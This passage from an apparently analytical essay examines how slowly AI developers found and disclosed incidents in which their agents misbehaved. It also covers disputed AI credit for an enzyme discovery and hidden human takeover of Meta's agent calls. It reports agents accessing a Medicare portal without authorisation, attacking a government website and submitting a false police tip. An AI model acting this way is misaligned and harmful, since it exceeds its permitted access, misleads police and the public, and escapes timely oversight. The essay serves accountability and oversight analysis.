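| Medicare portal | Nothing | OpenAI's review of earlier runs | 84 days |
| Philadelphia tip | An anonymous tip had arrived | Anthropic's review of test records | 81 days |

The delay was shortest in the case where the victim detected and announced the attack. This gave OpenAI a specific event to look for, and its wider search then uncovered the Medicare case. A company with complete records may still not know what is in them until someone gives it a reason to look.

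Most of the delay in the other two cases came before the developer noticed the incident. Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police. OpenAI took about two months to find the Medicare access and almost four weeks to report it. On 9 October, the Trump administration said AI companies must notify the parties affected by such incidents, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. A duty to report immediately after discovery would have brought the Philadelphia notice forward by only nine days. To give notice earlier than that, Anthropic would have had to check what its agents were submitting during the test or soon afterwards.

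Outsiders can sometimes detect such activity themselves. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* mentions that Transluce, an independent research laboratory, recorded a failed attack on the US Department of Education's website by agents presumably linked to OpenAI. As in Hugging Face's case, an outside observer could see the attempt but needed more evidence to say whose agents had made it.

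If agents had signed their requests with their operators' keys, the Philadelphia police could have seen at once that the tip came from Anthropic's software. An operator that wanted to hide could omit them, so signatures would help more with accidents than with deliberate attacks.

Three incidents at two companies are too few to establish how often agents do such things or how long it usually takes to discover them. They are also a biased sample, because they became public only after someone noticed them or a developer searched its records. Incidents that left no record, or that nobody looked for, can't appear in the table, so the sample probably makes developers' records look more reliable than they are.

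Many of the related cases also have little outside confirmation. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) withholds the names of the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but withholding the names leaves the public with only the company's account. In the Philadelphia case, the police published their own statement confirming that the tip existed and when it arrived.

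### Credit for a discovery

A company has little reason to invent a report that its agent broke into a website. Its word is weaker evidence when it claims that its model made a scientific discovery, because such a claim brings it prestige and customers.

In September, Reuters reported Anthropic's claim that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. The New York Times reported the same month that a research group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. Both claims can be true, because a model can help with a discovery after other people have done most of the work. Laboratory tests can establish whether the enzymes work as described, but not where the idea came from.

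The group's dated notes would show what it knew before it used Claude, and the complete conversations would show what it told Claude and what Claude replied. Claude didn't originate the central idea in that exchange if the idea was already in the findings the group supplied. If the idea first appeared in one of Claude's replies, Claude would have a much stronger claim to credit, though an expert would still have to judge whether the idea was an obvious next step from those findings.

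Someone could also give the problem to the same model without the group's findings. If it failed repeatedly, that would suggest the findings had been essential. If it succeeded, that would show that the model could have reached the idea alone, but not that it had done so in September. The tester would have to make sure the model hadn't learned of the discovery from its training data or the web.

Researchers who expect such a dispute can easily protect themselves by registering a hash of their notes before sharing unpublished findings with a model. They would also need a trustworthy copy of the conversation to show what the model added.

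### Calls that people completed

In a more ordinary case, Meta tested having human callers take over phone calls that its Muse agent couldn't complete. If a customer asks the agent to book a table and receives a confirmation, the restaurant can verify the booking, but the booking doesn't show whether the agent or a person arranged it.

A customer booking one dinner may not care whether the agent or a person completed the call, but it matters more to someone judging the agent by its results. Suppose the agent completes 70 of 100 calls alone, and people take over the other 30 and complete 24 of them. The service succeeds on 94% of calls, but the agent alone succeeds on 70%. A business that planned to use the agent without human callers would badly overestimate its success rate if it relied on the 94% figure.

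To separate the agent's work from a person's, Meta would need to record when a person joined each call and what the agent had already done. Labeling a call "completed by a human" would understate the agent's part if the agent got through a long menu, reached the right department and explained the request, and a person only confirmed the time. A recording of the call would settle most of these questions, but Meta would be more likely than the customer to have one.

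Some customers would want to know about the handover even if every call succeeded. For example, a patient who asks an agent to book a medical appointment may have to share private details with it, and may not expect a stranger to hear them.
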